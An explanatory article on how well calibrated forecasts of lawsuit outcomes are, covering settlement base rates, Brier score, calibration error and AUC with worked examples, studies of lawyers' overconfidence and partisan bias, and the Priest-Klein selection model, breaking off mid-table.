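# How well calibrated AI forecasts of litigation outcomes can be

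## What a litigation forecast predicts and how calibration is measured

A litigation forecast is a statement of how likely a lawsuit is to end in a particular way. Lawyers often give clients such forecasts, mostly in words ("a strong case") and sometimes in percentages. Researchers now produce them with statistical models and with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Forecasts in words are hard to check, but percentages can be compared with outcomes over many lawsuits. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the forecast outcome occurs in about 70% of the cases rated at 70%.

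A forecast usually starts with a client asking, "What are my chances?" The question has several answers because it does not name an event. The client may mean the chance of winning if a court decides the case, the chance of winning a judgment at all, the chance of a settlement, or the chance of getting at least, say, $200,000 by judgment or settlement. These probabilities can differ widely for the same lawsuit. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) covers 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. Plaintiffs won 22% of the cases and lost 44%, and the remaining 34% settled. A plaintiff picked at random from that sample therefore had a 22% chance of winning a judgment and a 56% chance of either winning or settling. Among the cases that did not settle, plaintiffs won 33%. A lawyer could honestly quote any of these three figures,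 but none of them measures how much money the client can expect.

### How civil cases end

A US civil case starts when a plaintiff files a complaint, and it rarely ends in a trial. Federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to the federal judiciary's yearly table, *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*.

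To find out what happens to the rest, Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trained a language model to recognize endings on docket sheets, the running lists that courts keep of everything filed or ordered in a case. They applied it to 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017, leaving out some special groups such as Social Security appeals and mass litigation. In about 84% of the cases the model found exactly one ending:

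| Ending | What happens | Share of single-ending cases |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | The docket shows that the parties agreed to end the case | 29.5% |
| Voluntary dismissal only | The plaintiff withdraws, and the docket shows no explicit sign of a deal | 25.9% |
| Other dismissal | The case is over for a reason outside the other categories | 22.7% |
| Transfer or remand | The case moves to another court | 8.5% |
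| Rule 12(b) dismissal | The court rejects the complaint early, for example because it has no jurisdiction or because the complaint states no valid claim | 5.8% |
| Summary judgment | The judge decides without a trial because no important fact is in real dispute | 4.1% |
| Default judgment | The plaintiff wins because the defendant never responds | 2.6% |
| Administrative closing | The court takes a dormant case off its active list | 0.5% |
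| Trial | A judge or jury hears the evidence and decides | 0.4% |

Cases that end without a trial include dismissals by a judge, summary judgments and defaults, as well as settlements. Alexander and colleagues trace the claim that 95% of cases settle, which many lawyers and legal websites repeat to clients, to early studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of filings and counted all the remaining cases as settlements. As trials become rarer, this method gives a higher settlement rate even if no more cases settle. In 1990, 4.3% of federal civil cases reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*, so subtraction would have given a settlement rate of 95.7%. For 2025 it would give 99.6%.

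The best-known careful estimate is that about two-thirds of filed cases settle. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers put the rate at 66.9% for two federal districts in 2009, and Alexander and colleagues found that figures of around 67% are the most common in the literature. Alexander and colleagues' own count depends on the definition of a settlement. About 30% of their cases have an explicit agreement on the docket. Counting every voluntary dismissal as well raises the figure to 57%, and adding settlements that court clerks had recorded and the model had missed raises it to 63%, in a slightly smaller set of cases. The gap between 30% and 57% comes from plaintiffs who withdrew without giving a reason, some because they had been paid and others because they had lost interest. Alexander and colleagues prefer the wider measure because the narrow one almost certainly misses real settlements,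 but the wider one includes cases in which only some of the claims or parties settled. About 12% of the cases had more than one ending.

State courts hear most civil litigation, and their records are worse. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2015) studied 925,344 civil cases that courts in ten counties closed in the year to June 2013. The recorded outcomes were dismissal (35%), a judgment of unspecified type (26%), default judgment (20%), settlement (10%), a decision after trial or arbitration (4%) and summary judgment (1%), with the rest unknown or other. A survey of large urban counties in 1992 found a settlement rate of 62%, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The 1992 researchers read individual case files, while the later study relied on codes in the courts' computer systems, and the NCSC thinks many of the "dismissed" cases had probably settled. The later study also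 included the lower courts that handle small claims, where a third of cases ended in default. Small claims may now make up a larger share of cases. *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*, a preliminary NCSC report from about 20 states and territories, found that most of the recent growth was in contract, small-claims and debt-collection cases. Better figures may be slow to come. Welsh's *But Is It Good* found that only a minority of federal districts and state court systems publish settlement numbers, and that those that do don't categorize them consistently.

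A forecaster needs to decide in advance what counts as a settlement, because different rules can classify the same lawsuit differently. Suppose a plaintiff files a bare notice of dismissal after a private payment. Under the wider measure of Alexander and colleagues, the parties have resolved the case. Lera and colleagues count a settlement only where the record identifies one and treat a dismissal that ends the case as a loss for the plaintiff, so they would probably record this lawsuit as a defeat. A forecast of "60% likely to settle" could therefore look too high under one rule and too low under the other.

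### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

Once the event is clear, two separate qualities make a set of forecasts good. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a study of image-recognition systems, puts it simply: if one collects all the items for which a model gives some label a probability of 30%, about 30% of them should really have that label. In symbols, let f be the stated probability and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Perfect calibration means

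P(Y = 1 | f = r) = r, for every value r between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If a lawyer gives a case a 70% chance of winning and then loses, the loss does not show that the forecast was wrong, since a calibrated forecaster loses three in ten of the cases given 70%. No real forecaster is perfectly calibrated, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) points out, and in practice evaluators measure how far the forecasts are from perfect calibration.

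Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. A common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a lawyer who halved a set of well-calibrated probabilities would mislead clients about their chances without changing the AUC.

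Both qualities need a point of comparison, and the natural one is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a group of cases before considering the details of any one case. The group is called the reference class, and the choice of group can change the base rate a great deal. In the federal data of Alexander and colleagues, the parties themselves resolved 75% to 80% of single-ending cases under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law, but only around 15% or fewer of prisoners' suits over prison conditions. The share also differed between districts, at about 77% in the Southern District of West Virginia and 27% in the Middle District of Tennessee.

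### Ten forecasts scored by hand

Suppose a lawyer gave forecasts in ten cases, all of which a court later decided. In five she put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 80%, and in the other five at 20%. Of the first five plaintiffs, three won. Of the second five, one did. (The cases are invented.)

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

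Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and yᵢ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower is better. The ten cases fall into four kinds:

| Stated chance | Outcome | Cases | Squared gap per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Win | 3 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 80% | Loss | 2 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 20% | Win | 1 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | Loss | 4 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.16 |

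The totals add up to 2.20, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.22. More than half of it comes from the two cases that the lawyer rated at 80% and lost. Because the errors are squared, a confident miss adds far more to the score than a hesitant one.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. One sorts the forecasts into groups with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

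ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |oₖ − fₖ|

For group k, nₖ is the number of forecasts, oₖ is the share in which the event happened, and fₖ is the average stated probability. In the lawyer's 20% group, one in five won, which matches her forecast exactly. In her 80% group, 60% won, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so her probabilities were off by ten percentage points on average. Five cases is a very small sample, however, and a lawyer whose 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would still see three or fewer wins out of five about a quarter of the time. Researchers often plot the same comparison as a reliability diagram, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every group falls on the diagonal.

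Four winners and six losers make 24 pairs for calculating the AUC. The winner had the higher forecast in 12 pairs, the forecasts were tied in 10, and the loser had the higher forecast in 2. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

Readers of a technical paper should check which probabilities went into its ECE. Work on neural networks commonly uses "top-label" calibration, a weaker version that measures only how often the outcome forecast as most likely occurs. It treats a 20% forecast of a win as an 80% forecast of a loss and groups it with the 80% forecasts of a win, so errors can cancel. If the one winner among the lawyer's 20% cases had lost, the side she favored at 80% would have won in eight of her ten cases, and her top-label ECE would be zero. That score would miss the two errors that matter most to a plaintiff deciding whether to continue: plaintiffs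 she rated at 80% would have won only 60% of the time, and plaintiffs she rated at 20% would never have won.

### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

Four of the ten plaintiffs won. A second lawyer who knows that 40% of such plaintiffs win could give every client that number. Her ECE would be zero, better than her colleague's, because 40% of the plaintiffs given that forecast won. But her forecasts would not distinguish stronger cases from weaker ones, so her AUC would be 0.5. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020), a machine-learning paper, describes the same problem in classification, where random guessing can bring the ECE close to zero despite very low accuracy if the classes in a test are equally common.

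The Brier score of the base-rate forecaster is easy to derive. If the base rate is p, the event happens in a share p of cases and each costs (1 − p)². In the remaining share, 1 − p, each case costs p². Together:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

With p = 0.4 this comes to 0.24. The first lawyer's 0.22 is slightly better, so her knowledge of the individual cases was worth something, though not much. When all forecasts within a group are identical, the Brier score splits up exactly:

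Brier score = p(1 − p) − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − p)² + Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)²

The middle term rewards a forecaster for separating cases into groups that turn out differently, and the last term penalizes miscalibration. For the first lawyer, the sum is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.22. She lost half of what she gained by telling strong cases from weak ones because she said 80% where 60% was right.

A Brier score therefore means little unless it is compared with p(1 − p), where p is how often the event happened in the cases tested. Someone who forecast a 0.4% chance of trial for every federal civil case would have scored about 0.004 in 2025, which is nearly perfect, without knowing anything about the cases. For the event "this case settles", with a base rate of two-thirds, the benchmark is 0.22, and the first lawyer's score would be no achievement. The benchmark is a little strict because nobody knows p beforehand.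 A forecaster who uses an earlier base rate q for every case scores p(1 − p) + (q − p)². If q is 45% and p turns out to be 40%, that score is only 0.0025 worse than the benchmark.

### Why accuracy cannot show whether 80% means 80%

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the outcome rated most likely is the one that occurs. It can also be high simply because one outcome is common. The US Supreme Court mostly takes cases in order to reverse the court below, and Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, calculates that always predicting "reverse" would have been right in 73% of the cases in the term that began in October 2024. In the study by Lera and colleagues, the model picked the correct one of three outcomes 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement".

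The deeper trouble is that accuracy throws the probability away. It registers only which side of the line a forecast falls on. Suppose the first lawyer had felt less sure about her five stronger cases and had said 60%, or had felt surer and had said 99%, while leaving the other five at 20%:

| Forecasts in the ten cases | Accuracy | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 70% | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
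| 80% and 20% | 70% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| 99% and 20% | 70% | 0.71 | 0.195 | 0.276 |
| 40% in every case | 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

The first three rows have the same accuracy and AUC. But a client who hears 99% is in a very different position from one who hears 60%, and the Brier score in the third row is worse than that of the lawyer who gives everyone the base rate. A reader told only "70% accuracy" could not tell these forecasters apart. Stiglitz notes that earlier attempts to predict the Supreme Court measured how many votes or cases they got right and did not examine calibration, so their published results don't show whether their probabilities could be trusted.

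People act on the probability. Lera and colleagues give the examples of plaintiffs deciding whether to file, defendants weighing an offer, insurers setting reserves (the money they put aside for claims) and litigation funders, who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. Suppose a court would award either $1 million or nothing, and each side would spend another $75,000 to reach judgment and bear its own costs. The true chance of a win is 60%, and the defendant knows it, so he will pay up to $675,000 to settle. If the plaintiff's lawyer also says 60%, her client should accept anything above $525,000, and the two sides can settle between those figures. But lawyers tend to be overconfident, and if she says 80%, the client will hold out for $725,000 and the talks will fail. The same error can lead a plaintiff to file a suit that isn't worth bringing. With $200,000 at stake and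 $130,000 in costs, suing would gain $30,000 on average if the chance of winning were 80%, but it loses $10,000 on average at the true 60%.

For an insurer, the errors add up across claims. If each of a hundred $1 million claims has a stated 20% chance of an adverse judgment, the insurer should reserve $20 million. If courts then rule against the policyholders in 30 of them, the insurer is $10 million short. An accurate base rate would have been enough to set the right reserve. A funder choosing ten lawsuits from the same hundred also needs discrimination, because the base rate assigns all of them the same probability.

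## How well lawyers predict the outcomes of their own cases

The claim that lawyers are overconfident rests largely on one survey of real cases. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked US litigators to pick one of their cases that was likely to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer stated the least favorable result she would still count as a win, and the probability, from 0 to 100%, of doing at least that well. After the trial date had passed, the researchers telephoned to ask how the case had ended and compared the result with this minimum goal. They obtained outcomes from 481 lawyers in 44 states, 70% of them in civil cases. Most of the civil lawyers wanted a certain sum of money or, if they represented the defense, a verdict for the defendant.

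On average the lawyers put their chances at 64%, and they met their goals in 57% of the cases. The gap of seven points is fairly small, but it hides larger errors that partly cancel out:

| Stated chance | Lawyers | Goals met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45% (average 27%) | 65 | 48% |
| 46–55% | 97 | about 50% |
| 56–65% | 65 | about 53% |
| 66–75% | 119 | about 60% |
| 76–85% | 80 | about 57% |
| 86–100% | 55 | 70% |

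The 48% comes from the paper, and the 70% comes from UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, an announcement from one researcher's university. The four figures in between are estimates calculated from the paper's significance tests, so they may be a few points off. Lawyers who thought their chances were about even succeeded in about half their cases. Every group with estimates above 65% was overconfident. Civil lawyers with estimates above 75% gave themselves an average chance of 81% but succeeded in 63% of their cases.

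The paper does not report the usual scores, but the same figures allow rough estimates. The ECE is about 0.13. The AUC is about 0.57, a little better than chance. The Brier score is about 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 a lawyer would have scored by predicting 50% for every case.

### Bias toward one's own side, and noise

"Overconfidence" can refer to two different errors. One is a lawyer's bias toward her own side, which leads her to overrate weak and strong cases alike. The seven-point gap between average confidence and average success measures this bias. But the least confident group of lawyers put their chances at 27% and succeeded 48% of the time, and a bias toward their own side cannot explain that underestimate.

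Random error in lawyers' estimates can make the high ones look overconfident and the low ones underconfident, even if the estimates are unbiased on average. Suppose that each of a thousand cases has a 57% chance of success, and that the lawyers' estimates are scattered evenly around 57%. Lawyers who say 85% will then succeed only 57% of the time, and so will those who say 30%. Real cases differ in strength, but the same pattern appears whenever estimates vary more than the true chances do. Very high estimates are then more likely to be too high than too low, and the reverse is true of very low estimates.

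The survey fits this pattern well. Stated confidence rises by at least 59 percentage points between the lowest and highest groups (from 27% to 86% or more), but success rises by only 22. According to a note in Kiser, Asher and McShane's *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008), an unpublished 1998 version of the study described the lawyers' predictions as "hardly above chance" and named the pattern "overextremity bias".

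Bias and noise need different corrections. Subtracting a few points from every forecast could remove a bias, but reducing the effect of noise requires pulling forecasts toward the base rate, which lowers the high ones and raises the low ones. Subtracting seven points from a forecast of 27% that should have been 48%, for example, would make it worse.

Factors other than noise may also help explain the low group. A lawyer who sees a 25% chance has good reason to negotiate and may reach her minimum goal through a settlement she did not expect. Some lawyers may also understate their chances, since Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues note that lawyers who have had dissatisfied clients tend to lower expectations deliberately.

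### Which lawyers were better calibrated

Average overconfidence depended heavily on whom the lawyer represented:

| Client | Lawyers | Average forecast | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% |

On average, lawyers for civil defendants were nearly right about their chances of reaching their goals, while lawyers for plaintiffs overestimated theirs by 13 points. The survey can't show why, but plaintiffs' lawyers may be more optimistic or may set goals that are harder to reach.

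Lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Those with ten years or less gave an average forecast of 65% and met their goals 57% of the time, compared with 63% and 55% for those with more than ten years. In their highest forecasts, both groups averaged 86% and were clearly overconfident. However, years in practice are a crude measure of experience, and the researchers did not ask how many similar cases each lawyer had handled. Marijke Malsch's earlier study of Dutch criminal lawyers found that specialists were better calibrated than general practitioners, so experience with one kind of case may help even if years of practice do not.

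Women were somewhat better calibrated than men. They were about as confident as men (65% against 64%) but met their goals more often (in 64% of cases against 55%). For forecasts between 66% and 75%, women were well calibrated and men were overconfident. Above 75%, both were overconfident. The sample had only 99 women, though, and the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Malsch also found women better calibrated, which makes the result more credible, but the evidence is too weak to justify adjusting a forecast for the lawyer's sex.

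### What the survey can and cannot establish

Meeting a minimum goal is different from winning. A lawyer can raise her success rate by setting a low goal, and 24% of the outcomes were better than the goal. The goal may also have mixed the most likely result at trial with the result the lawyer considered fair. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) point out in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that the researchers never asked which of these it reflected.

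Although the lawyers had picked cases that they expected to go to trial, 59% of the cases settled. Another 31% went to trial, and 10% ended in a dismissal, a summary judgment or some other ruling. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how well lawyers predict the way a case will end, including by settlement, than of how well they predict a court's decision. Lawyers also have some control over a settlement. A lawyer who gave herself an 80% chance of getting a certain sum can reach it by holding out, or miss it by advising her client to accept less.

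The researchers could use follow-ups from only 56% of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mainly because 331 cases had trial dates that moved beyond the end of the study. Slow cases may differ from quick ones, and the survey can't show which way losing the slow ones biases the results. Each lawyer gave only one forecast, so the data describe lawyers as a group, and some individuals may be well calibrated. The 1998 manuscript shows that at least part of the data is more than 25 years old.

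### Rejected settlement offers

Settlement negotiations provide a much larger body of evidence, though it concerns decisions and not stated probabilities. If a plaintiff turns down $100,000 and a jury then awards $60,000, refusing the offer cost the plaintiff $40,000. Kiser and colleagues looked for such cases in a publication that reports California verdicts. They collected 2,054 civil cases from 2002 to 2005 in which the two sides had negotiated, failed to agree and gone on to trial or arbitration. About a fifth of the state's litigation lawyers took part in these cases. The researchers recorded a "decision error" whenever a party's result was the same as or worse than the last offer it had rejected:

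| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with an error | 61% | 24% |
| Average cost of an error | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |
| Average cost over all cases | $26,400 | $277,300 |

In the remaining 15% of cases, the award fell between the offer and the demand, and neither side made an error. Earlier studies by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud and by Jeffrey Rachlinski found similar error rates, 56% to 65% for plaintiffs and 23% to 26% for defendants. But these studies all drew on the same California publication, so their agreement does not show that the rates hold elsewhere. The rates also vary by type of case. Plaintiffs made errors in 81% of medical malpractice cases, where they rarely won, and in 44% of contract cases. As in the survey, the lawyer's experience mattered little. The statistical models that best explained the errors included the type of case, the forum and the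 use of formal settlement offers, but no characteristics of the lawyers.

Plaintiffs can do worse at trial than under the offer they rejected in most cases, even if their lawyers' forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $500,000 and will otherwise get nothing. The defendant offers $100,000, the plaintiff demands $300,000, and both know the odds. Going to trial is worth $200,000 to the plaintiff on average before costs, so the plaintiff has reason to reject the offer and the defendant has reason to reject the demand. The plaintiff gets nothing in 60% of such cases, which counts as a plaintiff's error, and wins $500,000 in the other 40%, which counts as a defendant's error. Every trial therefore produces an error by one side, although neither side's forecast was wrong.

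The plaintiffs' decisions also look better in dollar terms than the error rate suggests. Across the three groups of cases combined, defendants' last offers averaged about $112,000 and awards about $536,000. Before trial costs, plaintiffs as a group gained a great deal by refusing, although the gain came from a minority of large verdicts. Kiser and colleagues recorded an offer of zero when the defendant had offered nothing, so they counted a plaintiff who received no offer and lost at trial as having made a "decision error", even though there was no money to accept.

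Failed negotiations are also a selected sample. Overconfidence makes talks more likely to fail. Cases with two realistic lawyers settle more often, which leaves no verdict to compare with the settlement. Misjudgments should therefore be more common in cases that go to trial than in litigation as a whole.

Under California law, a party that rejects a formal settlement offer and does no better at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs, a rule meant to encourage settlement. Plaintiffs made errors in 83% of cases where only the defendant had made a formal offer, compared with 61% where neither side had. Kiser and colleagues suggest that the threat of a penalty may encourage risk-taking. But the more sensible plaintiffs may also have accepted these offers, leaving the stubborn ones to go to trial. Data on trials alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

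The parties may have wanted more than money. Jeff Trueman, a mediator, objects that some lawyers define success in other ways and would try the same cases again. That is surely true of some, but it probably doesn't explain most of the errors. Gross and Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers about why their cases had gone to trial, and only three mentioned a wish for vindication.

### Does taking a side cause the bias?

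Lawyers choose their fields and often their clients, so a lawyer may have taken a case because she already thought highly of it, and her optimism may not come from her role as an advocate. She is still miscalibrated if the outcomes she gives an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time. Researchers can test whether representing a client distorts judgment by assigning sides at random. If two randomly formed groups study the same case and predict different results, at least one group must be wrong, and their assigned roles explain the difference.

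The best-known experiment of this kind, published by George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues in 1993, used the file of a real motorcycle accident in Texas. The plaintiff wanted $100,000, and the evidence about who had caused the collision was ambiguous. The researchers gave the file to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students, assigned each the role of plaintiff or defendant, and asked what a judge would award. As Stark and Milyavsky recount, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the defendants', a gap nearly half the $30,560 at which the expert standing in for the judge had valued the case. The students then negotiated in pairs. Pairs whose predictions were further apart took longer and failed to settle more often.

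Those students played the parties, and lawyers might be more detached. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, therefore studied moot court competitions, in which law students argue an invented appeal. At four law schools, students on average came to believe that the law favored the side they had been randomly assigned. They had typically spent more than 30 hours on their arguments.

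Less than an hour in a role is enough to bias predictions toward one's own side. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading US law schools take part in mock Supreme Court arguments of an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student represented the petitioner (the US government), one represented the respondent, and one played the judge. Most learned their role about 40 minutes before making a prediction. Half of the petitioner's lawyers predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20% of the respondent's lawyers and 40% of the judges. The gap was about the same size among students who had received their roles five days earlier, and it was similar for men and women.

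The 30-point gap is much larger than the seven points in the survey of real lawyers, but the two figures measure different things. Spamann's figure compares the share of students on each side who expected a given party to win. A student whose estimate moves from 45% to 55% switches her predicted winner, so small shifts in probability can produce a large gap. Spamann notes that the result is also consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

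Other evidence suggests that the effect on predictions can be small. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the motorcycle file to 468 law students at twelve schools and assigned each to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. When nothing was done to correct the bias, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did. The expert's value was now $45,840, so the gap was much smaller in relative terms than in 1993, and it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The gap was twice as large, at $16,351, when the students said what settlement would be fair. Representing a client seems to change a student's view of what is fair more than her view of what a judge will do, so a lawyer's sincere belief that her client deserves to win is poor evidence of what the court will decide.

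### Attempts to correct the bias

As an experiment within their survey, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had 212 of the lawyers list reasons they might fail to reach their goal before giving a probability. The lawyers mostly named weaknesses in the facts or unpredictable judges and juries, and only 3% of the first reasons concerned the lawyers' own skill or preparation. The average forecast was 64.3% both in this group and among the other 269 lawyers, and the sample was large enough to rule out that listing reasons lowered forecasts by more than about four points on average. Both groups were equally overconfident when they gave high forecasts. Lawyers who had listed reasons seemed better calibrated only when they gave low forecasts, and just 27 of them did.

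Students respond better. In 1997 Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff repeated the motorcycle experiment with 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case. The gap between the two sides' predictions shrank from more than $20,000 to less than $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. But the instructions also told the students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants', so they could have corrected for the bias without thinking much about their case. When Stark and Milyavsky used slightly weaker instructions, the gap between the two sides' predicted awards disappeared, but the gap in what they considered a fair settlement barely changed.

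To explain why the exercise works on students but not on lawyers, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers are more invested in their real cases and so resist correction more. Lawyers preparing for trial may also have already thought about the weaknesses of their cases, whereas students have just read the file. The exercise also addresses only one of the two errors. Thinking about how a case might fail can lower a forecast that is too high, but it can't help a lawyer identify which of her cases are strong. If much of the miscalibration comes from noise, that part would remain even if partisanship were eliminated.

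Simpler measures have done worse. Spamann reminded some of his students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner offered students €100 for accurate predictions in a simulated criminal case, but the bias remained. Mark Schweizer did remove the bias by having participants estimate the separate probabilities that enter into a calculation and then showing them the result. However, his participants were not lawyers, and the question was not a legal one.

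### Feedback and incentives

*How generalizable is good judgment?* lists weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as well-calibrated professionals, who all get regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but a litigator may wait years for the outcome of a case. If the case settles, she won't learn what the court would have decided.

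Lawyers find it harder to learn from their past forecasts when they misremember their goals. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues called the lawyers back and asked whether they had met their goals, without reminding them what the goals were. The lawyers claimed success in 66% of cases, but they had met their original goals in 57%. Two-thirds of those who had missed their goal were pleased with the result. The lawyers' average forecast of 64% was close to the success rate they remembered, so they would have seen no reason to change it.

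People may neglect useful information they already have when they forecast their own success, so poor feedback is probably not the only cause. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, a study of 629 new law students at the University of Illinois, found that they expected on average to finish ahead of 75% of their class. Their predictions were almost unrelated to their eventual grades (a correlation of 0.06). Their scores on the law school admission test, which they already knew, predicted the grades much better (0.41).

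Lawyers also have reasons to sound overconfident. In an earlier study of lawyers' predictions, Elizabeth Loftus and Willem Wagenaar argued that lawyers must "feel and display overconfidence" to attract and keep clients. A client who hears 60% from one lawyer and 80% from another may well hire the second. A lawyer who charges by the hour also earns more if the case continues. But a client who expected to win and then loses may not come back, so lawyers have a reason to understate the client's chances too, which is no better for calibration.

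In the 1998 version of the lawyers' survey, lawyers working for contingency fees, which pay them a share of what the client recovers, were as confident as the rest but won only 42% of their cases, compared with 56% overall. These lawyers should have a stronger reason to judge cases realistically, because they lose their own time and money if they are wrong, but this financial stake evidently did not make them calibrated. It may have made their calibration worse, since a lawyer whose income depends on winning has more reason to believe that she will.

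Confidence could still help clients if it made lawyers fight harder. *Optimistic Overconfidence* cites evidence that negotiators with higher expectations get better results. In the moot courts, however, Eigen and Listokin found that more overconfident students tended to be worse advocates. Even if confidence does help, a lawyer can argue confidently in court and still give her client a realistic estimate in private.

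Most clients have only one lawsuit, so they cannot check how accurate their lawyer's probability estimates are. Insurers and large companies hire the same lawyers repeatedly and could check by recording each forecast before the case ends. Even then, if a lawyer's 80% forecasts came true only 63% of the time, they would need about 50 of those forecasts to detect the error reliably.

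## Which disputes reach a court decision

Nobody can check a forecast of a court's ruling unless the court rules, and in most lawsuits the parties settle or the plaintiff withdraws first. Decided cases are therefore a sample that the parties have chosen. Parties have reasons to settle some disputes and fight others, so the sample isn't random, and its win rate may be a poor estimate of how the other cases would have ended. The selection effect is the resulting difference between decided cases and all disputes.

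Selection starts before anyone files a complaint. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1996) cites studies in which fewer than 10% of the victims of medical malpractice or defective products took legal action. Eisenberg and Farber argue that people who sue tend to be those who mind the cost and strain of litigation least, and that such people will also sue on weaker claims. Individuals probably differ more in this than companies, which have to watch their profits. If so, suits by individuals should reach trial more often and succeed less often than suits by companies. Eisenberg and Farber found both patterns in more than 200,000 federal suits filed between 1986 and 1994.

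Most of the research, however, starts with filed cases and examines which ones settle. *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate* (Lahav and Siegelman 2019) notes that writers on this subject often use "trial" loosely to mean any court decision. The word has the same meaning in the models below.

### The Priest-Klein model

The best-known account comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Their model places every dispute on a line according to its facts. Somewhere on the line is the legal standard, written y*. The plaintiff wins if the true facts of the case, y, lie at or beyond the standard, and loses otherwise. Suppose, for example, that a driver hit a pedestrian in heavy rain and that a court would find any speed of 50 mph or more negligent. Then y is the driver's true speed and y* is 50. (The speeds are invented.)

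Both sides know the standard, but neither knows the true speed. Each estimates it from skid marks and witnesses, with a random error that averages zero and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suppose the error's standard deviation, or typical size, is 5 mph. Each side knows its estimate is imprecise, so it converts the estimate into a probability. A plaintiff who estimates 50 mph thinks the true speed is equally likely to be above or below the standard, so she puts her chance of winning at 50%.

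The two probabilities then determine whether the case settles. Let P_p be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that she will win, and P_d the defendant's estimate of the same chance. J is the amount the court would award, C_p and C_d are the two sides' costs of going to trial, and S_p and S_d are their costs of settling. The plaintiff will accept any settlement that leaves her at least as well off as a trial, so her minimum is P_p × J − C_p + S_p. The defendant's maximum is P_d × J + C_d − S_d. They go to trial if the minimum is higher than the maximum. Writing C and S for the combined costs and rearranging gives

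P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J.

The right-hand side is the parties' combined savings from settling, as a share of the amount at stake. If $1 million is at stake and each party would save $75,000, the share is 15%, and the case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 15 percentage points.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, use a numerical example to show why this rule favors close cases. The two sides disagree by one standard deviation each time, with the defendant's estimate lower. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard, she sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%. If her estimate is two standard deviations below the standard, she sees a 2.2% chance and the defendant sees 0.1%. The table puts these figures into the driving case and adds a strong case for comparison:

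| Speed, as plaintiff and defendant estimate it | Plaintiff's chance, as each sees it | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Result |
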